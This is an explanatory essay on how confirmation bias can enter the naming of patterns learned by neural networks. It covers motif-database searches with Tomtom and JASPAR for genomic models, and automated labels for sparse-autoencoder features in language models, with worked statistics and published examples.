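# Confirmation bias in naming what a model has learned: motif databases and automated feature labels

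## What is being named, and how expectation can enter

A trained neural network stores what it has learned as unlabelled numbers. To find out what it has learned, researchers extract recurring patterns from the network and then decide what each pattern is. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or keep evidence in ways that favour what one already expects, can enter when they name the patterns. People recognise familiar things more readily than unfamiliar ones, and the tools that speed up naming can have a similar bias built in. The problem takes nearly the same form in two fields. In genomics, researchers train networks on DNA and usually look up the extracted patterns in a database of known ones. In the study of language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each pattern.

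### Transcription factors and their motifs

Transcription factors (TFs) are proteins that bind particular short DNA sequences and help switch genes on or off. A TF can usually bind several similar sequences, with several possible letters at some positions and hardly any variation at others. This short, variable pattern is the TF's motif. Biologists write a motif as a position weight matrix (PWM), a table of the TF's preference for A, C, G and T at each position.

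Suppose an experiment has found 16 binding sites for an invented transcription factor, each four letters long. The whole numbers in this table show how often each letter occurs at each position, and the weights are in brackets.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (−2.0) | 13 (+1.7) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |
| C | 1 (−2.0) | 1 (−2.0) | 2 (−1.0) | 4 (0) |
| G | 13 (+1.7) | 1 (−2.0) | 2 (−1.0) | 4 (0) |
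| T | 1 (−2.0) | 1 (−2.0) | 8 (+1.0) | 4 (0) |

Each weight is the base-2 logarithm of the letter's share divided by 0.25, the share it would have in random DNA. G makes up 13/16 of the letters at position 1, which is 3.25 times the random share, so its weight is about 1.7. A sequence's score is the sum of its weights. GATC scores 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.0 + 0 = 4.4, which makes it about 21 times as likely among the binding sites as in random DNA. CTTC scores −3, which makes it one eighth as likely. Positions 1 and 2 matter most, with about 1 bit each on a scale from 0 to 2 bits, while position 3 carries a quarter of a bit and position 4 carries none. The table treats every position separately, so it cannot express a rule such as "T here only if G there".

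A motif database is a collection of such tables with the names of their transcription factors. JASPAR, an open database that has existed for more than 20 years, stores the counts, and users calculate the weights themselves. *JASPAR 2026*, the paper on its latest expansion, reports 306 new profiles in the core collection, a rise of 12%, and 433 in a separate collection of unvalidated profiles, a rise of 60%. A pattern that matched nothing in an older release may therefore match something now.

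### From a trained network to a learned pattern

The networks discussed here predict the result of an experiment from DNA sequence alone. The experiment might be ChIP-seq, which recovers the stretches of DNA that a chosen transcription factor had bound in cells, or an accessibility assay, which identifies the stretches that are open to proteins rather than packed away. The network receives a few hundred or more letters of DNA, coded as a four-row table of zeros and ones, and returns a number such as the probability of binding. It does not need to be given motifs. If it predicts binding well on DNA held back from training, it must have learned patterns that correlate with binding, though they may not cause it.

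Nearly all of these networks begin with a layer of convolutional filters. A filter is a small table of learned weights, say 19 positions long with four weights at each, that slides along the sequence and scores every position, much as a PWM would. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, turned filters into motifs by running each filter over the test sequences and keeping the sequences whose best score was at least 70% of the filter's maximum possible score. From each of these, they took the letters under the filter at its best-scoring position. They then aligned these segments and calculated the frequency of each letter in each column. The result has the form of a motif whether or not the filter corresponds to one.

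A single filter often does not represent a whole motif. Koo and Eddy give a toy example with two filters, one for GTG and one for CAC. Neither is a whole motif, but a second layer can tell CACGTG from GTGCAC by the order in which the filters respond. They then trained networks on artificial sequences containing motifs of 12 transcription factors. The networks differed in max-pooling, which keeps only the highest filter score in each window and so blurs positions. With a first-layer window of 2 letters, later layers could still assemble fragments, and fewer than 1% of the first-layer filters resembled any implanted motif. With a window of 25, assembly became impractical, and 98% of the filters resembled an implanted motif. The two networks predicted almost equally well (0.966 and 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so high accuracy does not guarantee that a single filter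 is the right thing to name.

Attribution methods avoid the dependence on single filters by giving every letter of an input sequence a score for how much it raised or lowered the network's output. In the simplest version, the score is the gradient (how much the output changes per small change in the input) multiplied by the input. Because the calculation runs through the whole network, it does not matter how the network has divided a motif among its filters. The scores are noisy, however, and each set applies to only one sequence. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) details a method that combines scores from many sequences into motifs.

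The program adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from a null distribution, which the user can obtain by scoring shuffled DNA. It widens each window on both sides to make a "seqlet", a snippet of high-attribution sequence. It then compares seqlets in pairs, groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm, aligns the members of each group and averages them position by position. It also trims the edges, splits groups that seem to mix two patterns and merges groups that show the same pattern.

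All of this involves choices, including how to compare seqlets. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two candidates, one that shares only the 4 and has zeros elsewhere, and one that shares the other six values but not the 4. Correlation ranks the first candidate higher. The measure they adopted, a version of the Jaccard index, gives the first 4/11 and the second 7/11. The defaults matter too, because if fewer than 3% of windows pass the threshold, the program lowers it until 3% do, which leaves something to cluster even where little stands out.

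Researchers dispute how far to trust the result. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) call attribution scores unstable and the pipelines around them delicate and dependent on constant human intervention. They had reason to stress these problems because they were proposing a rival architecture, ARGMINN, in which each filter is meant to hold one motif. But Koo and Eddy, who were not offering a rival attribution method, also regard the faithfulness of attribution scores as an open problem.

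Either path leaves the researcher with a set of unnamed tables, the learned patterns. The current rewrite of the software, documented on PyPI as *tfmodisco-lite*, can produce a report that uses a comparison program called Tomtom to match each pattern with entries from a motif database. The stated purpose is to match the patterns with prior knowledge. Doing this by eye is feasible for one network with 30 filters, but hardly for the 1,259 networks, covering 240 transcription factors, that the JASPAR team trained on human ChIP-seq data and condensed into 353 motifs for the 2026 release. Those motifs are now in the database, so a learned pattern can match an entry that came from another network. If the two networks learned from similar data, they may share the faults in that data.

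### Features in language models

The units named in a language model are less tangible than strings of DNA letters. As the model processes text, its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more things than it has neurons if few of those things are active at once. Under this hypothesis, each thing corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons. A feature is a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

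To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the activity into many features, few of them active at once. If x is the list of activity values, the encoder computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Dz + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths in z. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. This objective does not measure meaning, so it is an assumption that sparse features are also meaningful, and Sharkey and colleagues count this assumption among the method's weak points.

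When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, so that the model had to work from the SAE's reconstruction of its activity, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. The features to be labeled are thus partly a product of the SAE, much as a learned DNA pattern is partly a product of clustering settings.

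Labeling is automated because there are sixteen million features. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 130 years to label them all. The person would also have to read texts on which each feature is active and guess what they have in common, and this guess is where prior beliefs can most easily influence the label.

### Confirmation bias in people

The classic experiment comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it followed the rule, which was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one, such as "increasing by two", and one announced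 nothing. The six had tried eight sets on average, including many that did not fit the rule they had in mind at the time. The 22 had tried fewer than four on average, and nearly all of them fitted the rule they had in mind. After students were told their rule was wrong, the next set they proposed still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, groups this and much later work under one definition, which is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". People typically do this unwittingly, even with hypotheses in which they have no stake. Nickerson connects part of it to a failure to compare how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Only the ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a pattern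 that really reflects a certain transcription factor matches that factor's motif nine times in ten. If patterns from other sources match it three times in ten, the ratio is 3 and a match is decent evidence. If they match it eight times in ten, the ratio is 1.125 and an identical-looking match is almost no evidence.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that Wason's students were not reasoning defectively but following a positive test strategy, which means they examined cases where they expected the property to be present. Whether this works depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Every sequence that fits the guess "increasing by two" also fits the true rule, "increasing", so positive tests always get a yes and cannot reveal the error. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been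 too broad, and only positive tests (1, 3, 5, for example) could have revealed the error. Klayman and Ha conclude that the strategy is a good general heuristic that fails under particular conditions. Those conditions can easily arise in naming. For example, if a feature responds to all capital cities and someone labels it "Paris", testing it on more texts about Paris will not reveal the mistake.

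Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of the task that greatly improved performance. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters sorted every set of numbers into one of two named classes, DAX and MED. People then tested each class as a rule in its own right. They tested the alternative because it now had a name, not because they had become more inclined to look for counterexamples.

### A person's bias and a procedure's bias

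A database search can return familiar answers more often than the evidence warrants. For practical purposes, this has the same effect as confirmation bias, even though the search has no beliefs or stake in the outcome. Klayman and Ha's analysis applies here because it attributes the error to a poor fit between a strategy and a task, and a program can follow a strategy just as a person can.

One way to tell bias in the procedure from bias in the person is to give the same patterns, database and settings to another analyst who does not know which transcription factor the experiment was about. If the same unwarranted names come back, the bias is in the procedure, and keeping analysts ignorant of the hypothesis will not remove it. When two analysts keep different parts of identical output, the bias lies with people, so a better search program will not help. In practice the two sources mix, since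 somebody chose the database and the threshold. Expectation can reach the final list of names by three routes, which depend to different degrees on the procedure and the person.

Expectation enters most plainly through a closed list of possible answers. A search can return only what the database contains, so it cannot name a transcription factor whose motif nobody has recorded. Nickerson describes the human counterpart, a tendency to fit what one sees into "the taxonomic bins at hand" and then to look for signs that the bins are adequate. A language model that writes labels has no explicit list, but it has a limited stock of short, likely descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A model that favours the likeliest phrase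 would have been unlikely to suggest it.

A procedure may also report the nearest answer even when none fits. A minimum standard for a match guards against this. TF-MoDISco applies one internally when it breaks up a group of fewer than 30 seqlets, moving each seqlet to the most similar remaining group only if the similarity exceeds 0.2. Requests for a description often have no such minimum. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people who looked at the inputs that most strongly activate a direction in a network could find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They therefore want every description treated as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

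Uneven scrutiny is closest to what psychologists usually mean by confirmation bias. The analyst accepts expected answers without further checks, but doubts unexpected ones and drops them or explains them away. Koo and Eddy note that researchers had explained filters without a match as fragments of known motifs, or as new motifs missing from the database. Either explanation may be right in a given case, but both assume that first-layer filters learn motifs, which Koo and Eddy's experiments showed to be false for some architectures. Tseng and colleagues instead counted unmatched patterns against the method that produced them. They matched each pattern to the closest relevant known motif and classed those without a match as "extraneous". This is fair on simulated data, where the experimenters know every motif they put in, but on real data it would penalize a method for discovering a new motif.

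Suppose, as an invented example, that a network yields 100 patterns and 70 of them match a database entry. Ten of those 70 are artefacts, patterns that come from the experiment or the analysis rather than the biology, and they happen to resemble a known motif. Of the 30 patterns without a match, 15 are artefacts and 15 are real motifs that nobody has recorded. An analyst who accepts every match and discards the rest as noise publishes 70 names, 10 of them wrong, and loses all 15 new motifs. The published list agrees with the database only because the analyst removed every pattern that did not match. If the analyst had instead put all 100 patterns through a check that removes 80% of artefacts and keeps all real motifs, 80 patterns would have remained: 60 known motifs, 15 new ones and 5 artefacts.

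## Searching a motif database step by step

Researchers usually identify matches with Tomtom, a program that Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying similarity between motifs* (2007). It compares a learned pattern, the query, with every motif in a database, the targets. For each target, it calculates how often chance alone would produce an equally good match. The meaning of that number depends on how the program defines chance.

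### How Tomtom compares two motifs

Tomtom first scores how similar each query column is to each target column. By default, the score is the negative of the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the letter shares, so higher scores mean closer columns. Suppose a query column has 70% A and 10% of each other letter. A target column with the same shares scores 0, and one with 70% G and 10% of each other letter scores −0.85. Gupta and colleagues implemented seven such measures and were surprised to find that this simple one worked best.

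The program then slides the query along the target one position at a time, without gaps, and does the same with the target's reverse complement, which is the same motif read from the other DNA strand. At each position, or offset, it adds up the scores of the overlapping columns. A total over ten columns can't be compared directly with a total over four, so Tomtom converts each total into a P-value, the probability that a random motif would score at least as well at that offset. The random motif consists of columns drawn independently from all the motif columns in the database.

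Tomtom does not have to draw any random motifs, because it can calculate the distribution of their scores by dynamic programming, which builds up a long calculation from the results of shorter ones. It scores every query column against every database column and rounds the scores to whole numbers from 1 to 100. If Aᵢ(x) is the probability that the first i columns total x, and fᵢ₊₁(y) is the share of database columns that score y against the next query column, then

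Aᵢ₊₁(x) = Σ Aᵢ(x − y) · fᵢ₊₁(y), summed over all scores y.

Suppose scores run only from 1 to 3. The first query column scores 1 against 50% of database columns, 2 against 30% and 3 against 20%. The second scores 1 against 60%, 2 against 30% and 3 against 10%. A total of 6 requires two 3s, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A total of 5 can come from 3 + 2 or 2 + 3, with probability 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. An alignment that totals 5 therefore has a P-value of 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11.

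Tomtom tries N offsets and keeps the one with the smallest P-value, P\*. Choosing the best of many offsets makes P\* exaggerate the evidence. To correct for this, Tomtom treats the offsets as independent and calculates the probability that at least one would do this well by chance, 1 − (1 − P\*)ᴺ. It uses this probability as the P-value for the pair of motifs.

### E-values and q-values

Tomtom also corrects for the number of targets in the database by multiplying the pair's P-value by that number. The result is the E-value, the number of equally good matches expected for the query in a random database of the same size.

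A query of 10 columns and a target of 11 can overlap in 20 ways on each strand, so N = 40. If the best offset has P\* = 0.000001, the pair's P-value is about 0.00004. The E-value is then about 0.04 in a database of 900 motifs and about 0.11 in one of 2,633. With a cutoff of E ≤ 0.1, the pattern gets a name only from the smaller database, although the two motifs and their resemblance are the same. This correction is appropriate because a larger database offers more opportunities for a chance match, but it means that a pattern's status as matched or unmatched depends partly on the database.

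A match's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which the match would still be accepted. The false discovery rate is the expected share of chance matches among all accepted matches. In the simplest version, the analyst ranks the P-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of targets and divides it by its rank. The q-value is the smallest result at that rank or any later one. Suppose the four best P-values among 900 targets are 0.00004, 0.0001, 0.00012 and 0.002. The results are 0.036, 0.045, 0.036 and 0.45. If no later result is below 0.45, the first three matches have a q-value of 0.036 and the fourth has 0.45.

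This makes q-values sensitive to near-duplicates in the database. If 40 related motifs all match a query with P-values of 0.001 or less, the weakest match can have an E-value of 0.9 but a q-value of about 0.02. The related matches lower one another's q-values, even though all 40 may amount to one piece of evidence.

Gupta and colleagues checked these statistics in two ways. First, they shuffled the columns of the 292 motifs in the TRANSFAC database and searched with randomly chosen queries, repeating this 1,000 times. The resulting 291,000 P-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they rarely deviated from this by more than a factor of two. Second, they rebuilt known JASPAR motifs from small samples of their binding sites. Tomtom ranked the original motif first, with an E-value of at most 0.01, in 92.7% of searches with five sites per motif and 99.0% with ten. Tomtom is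 therefore very good at finding the original when a pattern is a noisy copy of a database motif.

### What counts as chance

The shuffling test shows that the arithmetic is right, because the shuffled motifs were random in the way the calculation assumes. It doesn't show whether meaningless patterns from a neural network are random in the same way. A small P-value means that the query resembles the target more closely than it would resemble a motif assembled from shuffled columns of real motifs.

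Tomtom calculates its P-value by randomising the target and taking the query as given, so a small P-value does not mean that the query is a real binding site. A pattern produced by a flaw in the experiment gets the same small P-value as a genuine copy if it happens to look like a known motif. A small P-value also does not mean that the network uses the pattern to make predictions, since Tomtom receives a table of letter frequencies and no information about the network. The ratio that Nickerson stressed requires the probability that a pattern from some other source would match equally well, which Tomtom does not supply.

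Researchers nevertheless often treat a match as confirmation. Dey (2026) trained a network to classify DNA sequences as coming from normal cells or from cells with a gene knocked out, and described the motifs extracted from the network as "further validated" with Tomtom and two other programs. Tomtom can only show that the motifs resemble known ones. That may be a good reason to investigate them, but validating them would take evidence from outside the comparison.

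The shuffled columns are too simple even as a model of motifs. Real motifs often contain stretches of uninformative columns, in which all four letters are about equally common. Drawing columns independently breaks up these stretches, so two motifs can seem too similar to match by chance merely because both contain one.

### Database, similarity measure and overlap

The choice of database affects both the P-value and the correction for multiple targets. In a question on the program's help forum, *Does the number of query or target motifs affect the Tomtom p-value?*, Andy (2018) compared one learned pattern with the motifs of two related transcription factors, FOXD1 and FOXI1. He searched once with only those two motifs as targets and once with all 97 motifs in his database.

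| Target | P-value with 2 targets | E-value | P-value with 97 targets | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOXD1 | 0.0425 | 0.085 | 0.00224 | 0.22 |
| FOXI1 | 0.0599 | 0.12 | 0.000173 | 0.017 |

The E-values here are the P-values multiplied by the number of targets. With a cutoff of E ≤ 0.1, the first search matches the pattern to FOXD1 but not FOXI1, and the second does the reverse. In the first search, every "random" column came from one of the two FOX motifs, so random motifs looked much like the real ones. Charles Grant, one of Tomtom's developers, replied that the P-value depends on the targets and recommended searching the larger database and using the E-value or q-value. According to the documentation of *runTomTom*, an R function for running Tomtom, P-values are inaccurate with fewer than 50 targets. An analyst who narrows the database to a few expected transcription factors therefore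 gets inaccurate P-values and also can't find an unexpected factor.

The way a program calculates similarity also affects the score. *Motif comparisons and P-values*, a guide to another motif program, compares the same pair of motifs three times by Pearson correlation. The score is 0.51 with the default settings, 0.31 after normalisation and 0.94 with a check on the information content of the columns.

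Under Euclidean distance, two columns in which all four letters are equally common get a perfect score, just as two columns of pure A do. Tanaka, Bailey and colleagues (2011) showed the effect of this in *Improved similarity scores for comparing motifs*. When they searched a set of yeast motifs against itself, Tomtom matched the motifs of the proteins DIG1 and HAP4 by aligning their uninformative columns. The match had a P-value of 0.00014 and a q-value of 0.0068, which most analysts would accept. In a database of 386 mouse motifs searched against itself, 22.9% of the alignments with P-values below 0.05 consisted entirely of columns with less than half a bit of information.

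To remedy this, they took account of the columns that an alignment leaves out. They take each aligned column's score and subtract the median score of that query column against the whole database. The median for a column of pure A was −1.05, so a perfect match scores 1.05. An uninformative column is fairly close to everything and has a median of −0.55, so a perfect match scores only 0.55. Lining up four informative columns now scores about 4.2, compared with about 2.2 for four uninformative ones. Tomtom then picks the offset with the highest total instead of the smallest P-value, and calculates how often the best of all the offsets would score that well by chance.

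With this change, the share of uninformative alignments in the mouse test fell below 0.1%, and Tomtom retrieved the right motif as well as before. Tanaka and colleagues also tried a better model of chance, using random motifs with realistic stretches of uninformative columns, but this alone reduced the share only to 13.7%. Tomtom now takes unaligned columns into account unless the user switches this off, according to the manual for the MEME Suite, the software collection that includes it. For results from before the change, or from a search with it switched off, it is worth checking which columns line up.

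The default minimum overlap is one column, so the threshold usually has to exclude short overlaps. As a rough guide, suppose that one database column in ten fits a given query column as well as the target column does. An overlap of one such column then has a P-value of 0.1, an overlap of three has 0.001, and an overlap of six has one in a million, as in the earlier example. An overlap of one or two columns will therefore fail a strict threshold but might pass a loose one. Requiring an overlap of at least five or seven columns prevents this, but a pattern 19 letters long can still be named on the basis of a seven-column match, leaving the other twelve unexplained. The manual also describes an option that requires the shorter motif to lie entirely within the longer one.

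### Thresholds in published work

Tomtom's default threshold is q ≤ 0.5, which allows half the matches in a list to be due to chance. This is reasonable for listing candidates that someone will examine, but far too loose for assigning names. The defaults of *runTomTom* are an E-value of at most 10 and an overlap of at least five letters, and the analysis code in *De Novo Motif Finding* uses the same settings. *De novo computational identification of stress-related sequence motifs and microRNA target sites*, a plant study, used E ≤ 0.05 and an overlap of at least seven letters to decide which of its own motifs were duplicates.

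To compare such thresholds, suppose that a network yields 600 patterns unrelated to any known motif. The database is the 2024 release of JASPAR, which has 2,346 entries (Schreiber 2025, *Tomtom-lite*).

| Threshold | Example of its use | Chance matches expected in total |
|---|---|---|
| E ≤ 0.01 | Gupta and colleagues, retrieval test | 6 |
| E ≤ 0.05 | *De novo computational identification of stress-related sequence motifs and microRNA target sites* | 30 |
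| E ≤ 10 | *runTomTom*, default | 6,000 |
| P ≤ 0.05, uncorrected | One reading of Li's article, discussed below | about 70,000 |

An uncorrected P-value can be appropriate when the target motif is fixed in advance, because there is only one comparison to account for. *Structure-based learning to predict and model protein–DNA interactions and transcription-factor co-operativity* also uses P ≤ 0.05, but to compare the motif predicted for a transcription factor with that factor's experimental motif. In a search of the whole database, the same cutoff would allow about 117 chance matches per pattern.

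Readers therefore need to know which statistic an article used. In *DeepGeSeq*, Li (2026) presents a software library and uses it to retrain two published network designs, Basset and DeepSEA, on data about open DNA in mouse cells. Li turned 600 Basset filters and 320 DeepSEA filters into motifs and searched the JASPAR and CIS-BP databases for matches, using a "*P*-value cutoff of .05". Li mentions no correction for the number of targets, but names one for a separate analysis of genetic variants.

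Li's results do not settle whether the cutoff was uncorrected. If it was, nearly every filter should have had a match, since even with only 60 unrelated targets, a meaningless filter would have a 95% chance of at least one. In JASPAR, however, only 320 of the 600 Basset filters and 137 of the 320 DeepSEA filters had a match, which suggests that the cutoff applied to a q-value or E-value. But all 600 Basset filters had a match in CIS-BP, and all 320 DeepSEA filters matched Basset motifs from an earlier study, which fits an uncorrected cutoff. Li calls the DeepSEA motifs "identical" to the earlier ones, although the DeepSEA motifs are 8 letters long and the Basset motifs are 19. Chance could explain all 600 CIS-BP matches if the cutoff was an uncorrected P-value, but only about 30 if it was an E-value.

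### Faster searches and the best match

Until recently, Tomtom's speed limited how much researchers could name this way. Tomtom recalculates the chance distribution for every pair of motifs. Schreiber's version, Tomtom-lite, stores and reuses these distributions, approximates the medians and runs on several processor cores at once. Comparing the 2024 release of JASPAR with itself took about 5.8 seconds instead of 2,420, a roughly 417-fold speed-up. Tomtom-lite was about 1,000 times faster with 16,384 targets and eight processing threads, but only two to three times faster with a single target.

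The approximations reduce accuracy only slightly. The logarithms of the old and new P-values had a correlation of 0.99988. Agreement was slightly weaker for the 1.8% of comparisons with P-values below about 0.001, and Schreiber cautions that the approximations may slightly affect how strong matches rank against each other. Such changes in rank matter to anyone who keeps only the first match, as *Reconstruction of novel transcription factor regulons through inference of their binding sites* did with the original program.

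The same 1.8% means that an average JASPAR motif resembles about 42 entries in the database, itself included, with a P-value below about 0.001. Chance would produce two or three. Many entries are thus close relatives, and a pattern that resembles one of them will often resemble dozens. Small differences in score then decide which name comes first on the list.

The greater speed also allows researchers to name individual seqlets, the snippets that TF-MoDISco would normally average into a pattern. Schreiber took a network trained on the human cell line K562 and matched 634,776 seqlets with JASPAR in about 20 minutes. A single seqlet contains much less information than an average of thousands, so its best match is more likely to be a coincidence. For stretches of genome, the command-line tool in *memesuite-lite*, the package that contains Tomtom-lite, prints only the best match and the negative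 base-2 logarithm of its P-value. The five sample lines in the documentation have values from 10.2 to 14.0, which correspond to E-values between 0.14 and 1.9 when the P-values are multiplied by 2,346 targets. One of the five names is SKO1, a yeast transcription factor, although the sample includes a chromosome 27 and yeast has only 16 chromosomes. The default database covers many kinds of organism, and the tool returns the nearest entry from any of them.

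A TF-MoDISco report can list more than one candidate match for a learned pattern. The current software on PyPI adds matches only if the user supplies a motif database. An older report covers an experiment that mapped where the transcription factor E2F6 binds in human embryonic stem cells (ENCODE, *Experiment summary for ENCSR000BSI*, 2012). The report lists up to ten matches for each of 12 learned patterns. Its main images of the patterns show attribution scores, but the search used letter frequencies, so letters that hardly affect the network's output can still affect the name.

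The second most common pattern, from 3,592 seqlets, has E2F6 itself as its best match, with a q-value of 0.00016. The third, from 2,263 seqlets, has no match. For the fourth, from 313 seqlets, the motifs of TBX20, MGA, TBX15 and TBX1 share a q-value of 0.00039, with TBX20 listed first. A researcher who keeps only the top match would call this pattern TBX20. One who knows that MGA and E2F6 belong to the same protein complex would choose MGA and would probably be right, but would be relying on prior knowledge, because the q-values do not favour either name.

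## What a match shows about the model

A match shows that a learned pattern resembles a database entry. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the network has learned the biology behind its training data. Checking that conclusion requires a case where the right answers are already known. Koo and Eddy created one by planting motifs in artificial sequences.

### An experiment with planted motifs

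Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from those of 12 transcription factors. The networks were trained to predict which of the 12 factors had a motif in each sequence. The main designs all had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters long, and differed only in max-pooling. The first pooling window ranged from 1 letter (no pooling) to 100. Koo and Eddy trained each design five times and ran Tomtom on the filters with a cutoff of E ≤ 0.1. They counted matches to any vertebrate motif in JASPAR, then to a planted motif.

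| First pooling window | Accuracy (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif | Share of matches that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% | 28% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 99% |

The last column divides the matches to planted motifs by all matches. In the first row, the five networks had 150 filters in total. Of these, 36 matched a JASPAR motif, but only one of the 36 matched a planted motif. An analyst who didn't know which motifs were planted would have named the other 35 filters after motifs unrelated to the task. By Tomtom's statistics, this cutoff should give at most 0.1 chance matches per filter, or 15 in total. The excess probably arises because the filters held fragments of real motifs, and a fragment of one motif can resemble parts of many others.

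Filters can learn fragments of motifs because training changes a filter only while the change reduces the prediction error. With a small pooling window, later layers can assemble the fragments, so the error is already low and training does not extend them. With a window of 25 letters, the network cannot tell the motifs apart until single filters hold whole ones, so training keeps changing the filters toward whole motifs.

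The network without pooling had learned the motifs in its second layer, where 90.0% of filters matched a JASPAR motif and 84.7% matched a planted one. Its first-layer match rate of 24% therefore understated what the network had learned, and nearly all the names from those first-layer matches were wrong.

Koo and Eddy also trained networks with filters only three letters long, too short to hold any of the planted motifs. A network with a small pooling window still predicted well (0.968), and 23.3% of its filters matched a JASPAR motif, though never a planted one. A network with a large window barely learned the task (0.648), yet 16.0% of its filters had a match. So in this experiment, the search matched roughly 20% of filters even when none contained a whole motif.

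The pattern was similar on real DNA, with data from ChIP-seq experiments on the same 12 factors. Without pooling, 22.7% of filters matched a motif in the database, and 2.0% matched the motif of a factor in the experiments. With a pooling window of 25, the figures were 93.3% and 74.7%. Some of the matches to other factors' motifs may be correct here, since real binding sites often lie next to those of other factors. The network without pooling had the lowest match rate and predicted slightly better (0.918 against 0.903).

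### Changing the match rate without changing the accuracy

Like pooling, the choice of activation function matters. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) replaced ReLU, the function usually applied to the first layer's output, with an exponential. ReLU passes positive values on unchanged, but an exponential magnifies them, so a filter that responds weakly to background DNA sends a lot of noise to the later layers. Training can then succeed only if the filters respond to little besides whole motifs.

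With the exponential function, 94% to 95% of filters matched a planted motif, even in networks with small pooling windows. In a small-window network with softplus, 36.6% of filters had a match, and nearly all of those matches were irrelevant. Koo and Ploenzke also trained two versions of the Basset design, which predicted about equally well. The match rate was 37.0% with ReLU and 61.7% with the exponential function. *ExplaiNN*, which describes a network made of many single-filter units, adopted the exponential function for this reason.

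*Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?*, a 2025 preprint, reports a more optimistic result from simulations of more than 1,000 ways motifs could determine an outcome. A single convolutional layer was enough to discover motifs, and most network designs could model motifs and their interactions. This does not contradict Koo and Eddy, whose networks also learned the motifs somewhere. But reading the motifs directly from the network and reading them through gradients gave overlapping but not identical sets, so the list of names also depends on the extraction method. The simulations also assumed that motifs determine the outcome, which is part of what a researcher with real data wants to find out.

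### Match rates as validation

If a paper reports only a match rate, readers cannot tell which row of Koo and Eddy's table applies, even if the model is highly accurate, because all three rows have high accuracy. A very high match rate is more reassuring than a middling one, but the rate also depends on the cutoff. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a JASPAR search for motifs that the program DALE discovered for 119 transcription factors, and treats the result as confirmation that the motifs are biologically meaningful. For the same set of motifs, 94% of the factors had a match by the loosest criterion, 78% with E < 0.05, and 46% with E < 0.001. These rates count a match with any JASPAR entry. Since each factor's identity was known, the rate of matches to the correct factor would have been more informative.

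Basnet and Cheng (2026), in *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings*, similarly attribute their model's biological interpretability to its recovery of 160 known JASPAR motifs. The model, TransBind, has 320 first-layer filters and a pooling window of 13 letters. Koo and Eddy's networks with a window of 10 mostly held whole motifs, so TransBind's filters may well do so too. That inference rests on the model's design, however, and the count of 160 adds little support without an estimate of how many matches filters that hold no motifs would produce.

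Koo and Eddy's results allow an estimate of that background. Four of their designs, those with windows of 1 and 2 letters and the two with three-letter filters, had almost no whole motifs in the first layer. Of the 600 filters in these designs, 131 (22%) matched something in JASPAR and two (0.3%) matched one of the 12 planted motifs. In the networks with a window of 25, 98.7% of filters matched something in JASPAR and 98.0% matched a planted motif. A filter in these networks was thus about 4.5 times as likely to match anything in JASPAR as a filter in the first group, and about 300 times as likely to match a planted motif. The second ratio is rough because it rests on two filters, but it is far larger than the first.

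The background rate has to come from the same kind of network. The networks with a window of 4 had a match rate of 45.3%, and applying the 22% background rate to them would suggest that about 31% of their filters held a planted motif. The true share was about 13%. The estimate would be too high because 37% of the remaining filters in those networks also had a match.

### The case for matching

Recovering a known motif is a positive control, a test on a case where the right answer is known and a sound method should find it. If a network trained on the binding sites of CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, yields nothing resembling that motif, something has gone wrong in the data, the training or the extraction. Studying unfamiliar patterns with an open mind would not reveal the problem as quickly. As the factor of 300 shows, the control is powerful because meaningless patterns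 rarely match a motif on a short list drawn up beforehand.

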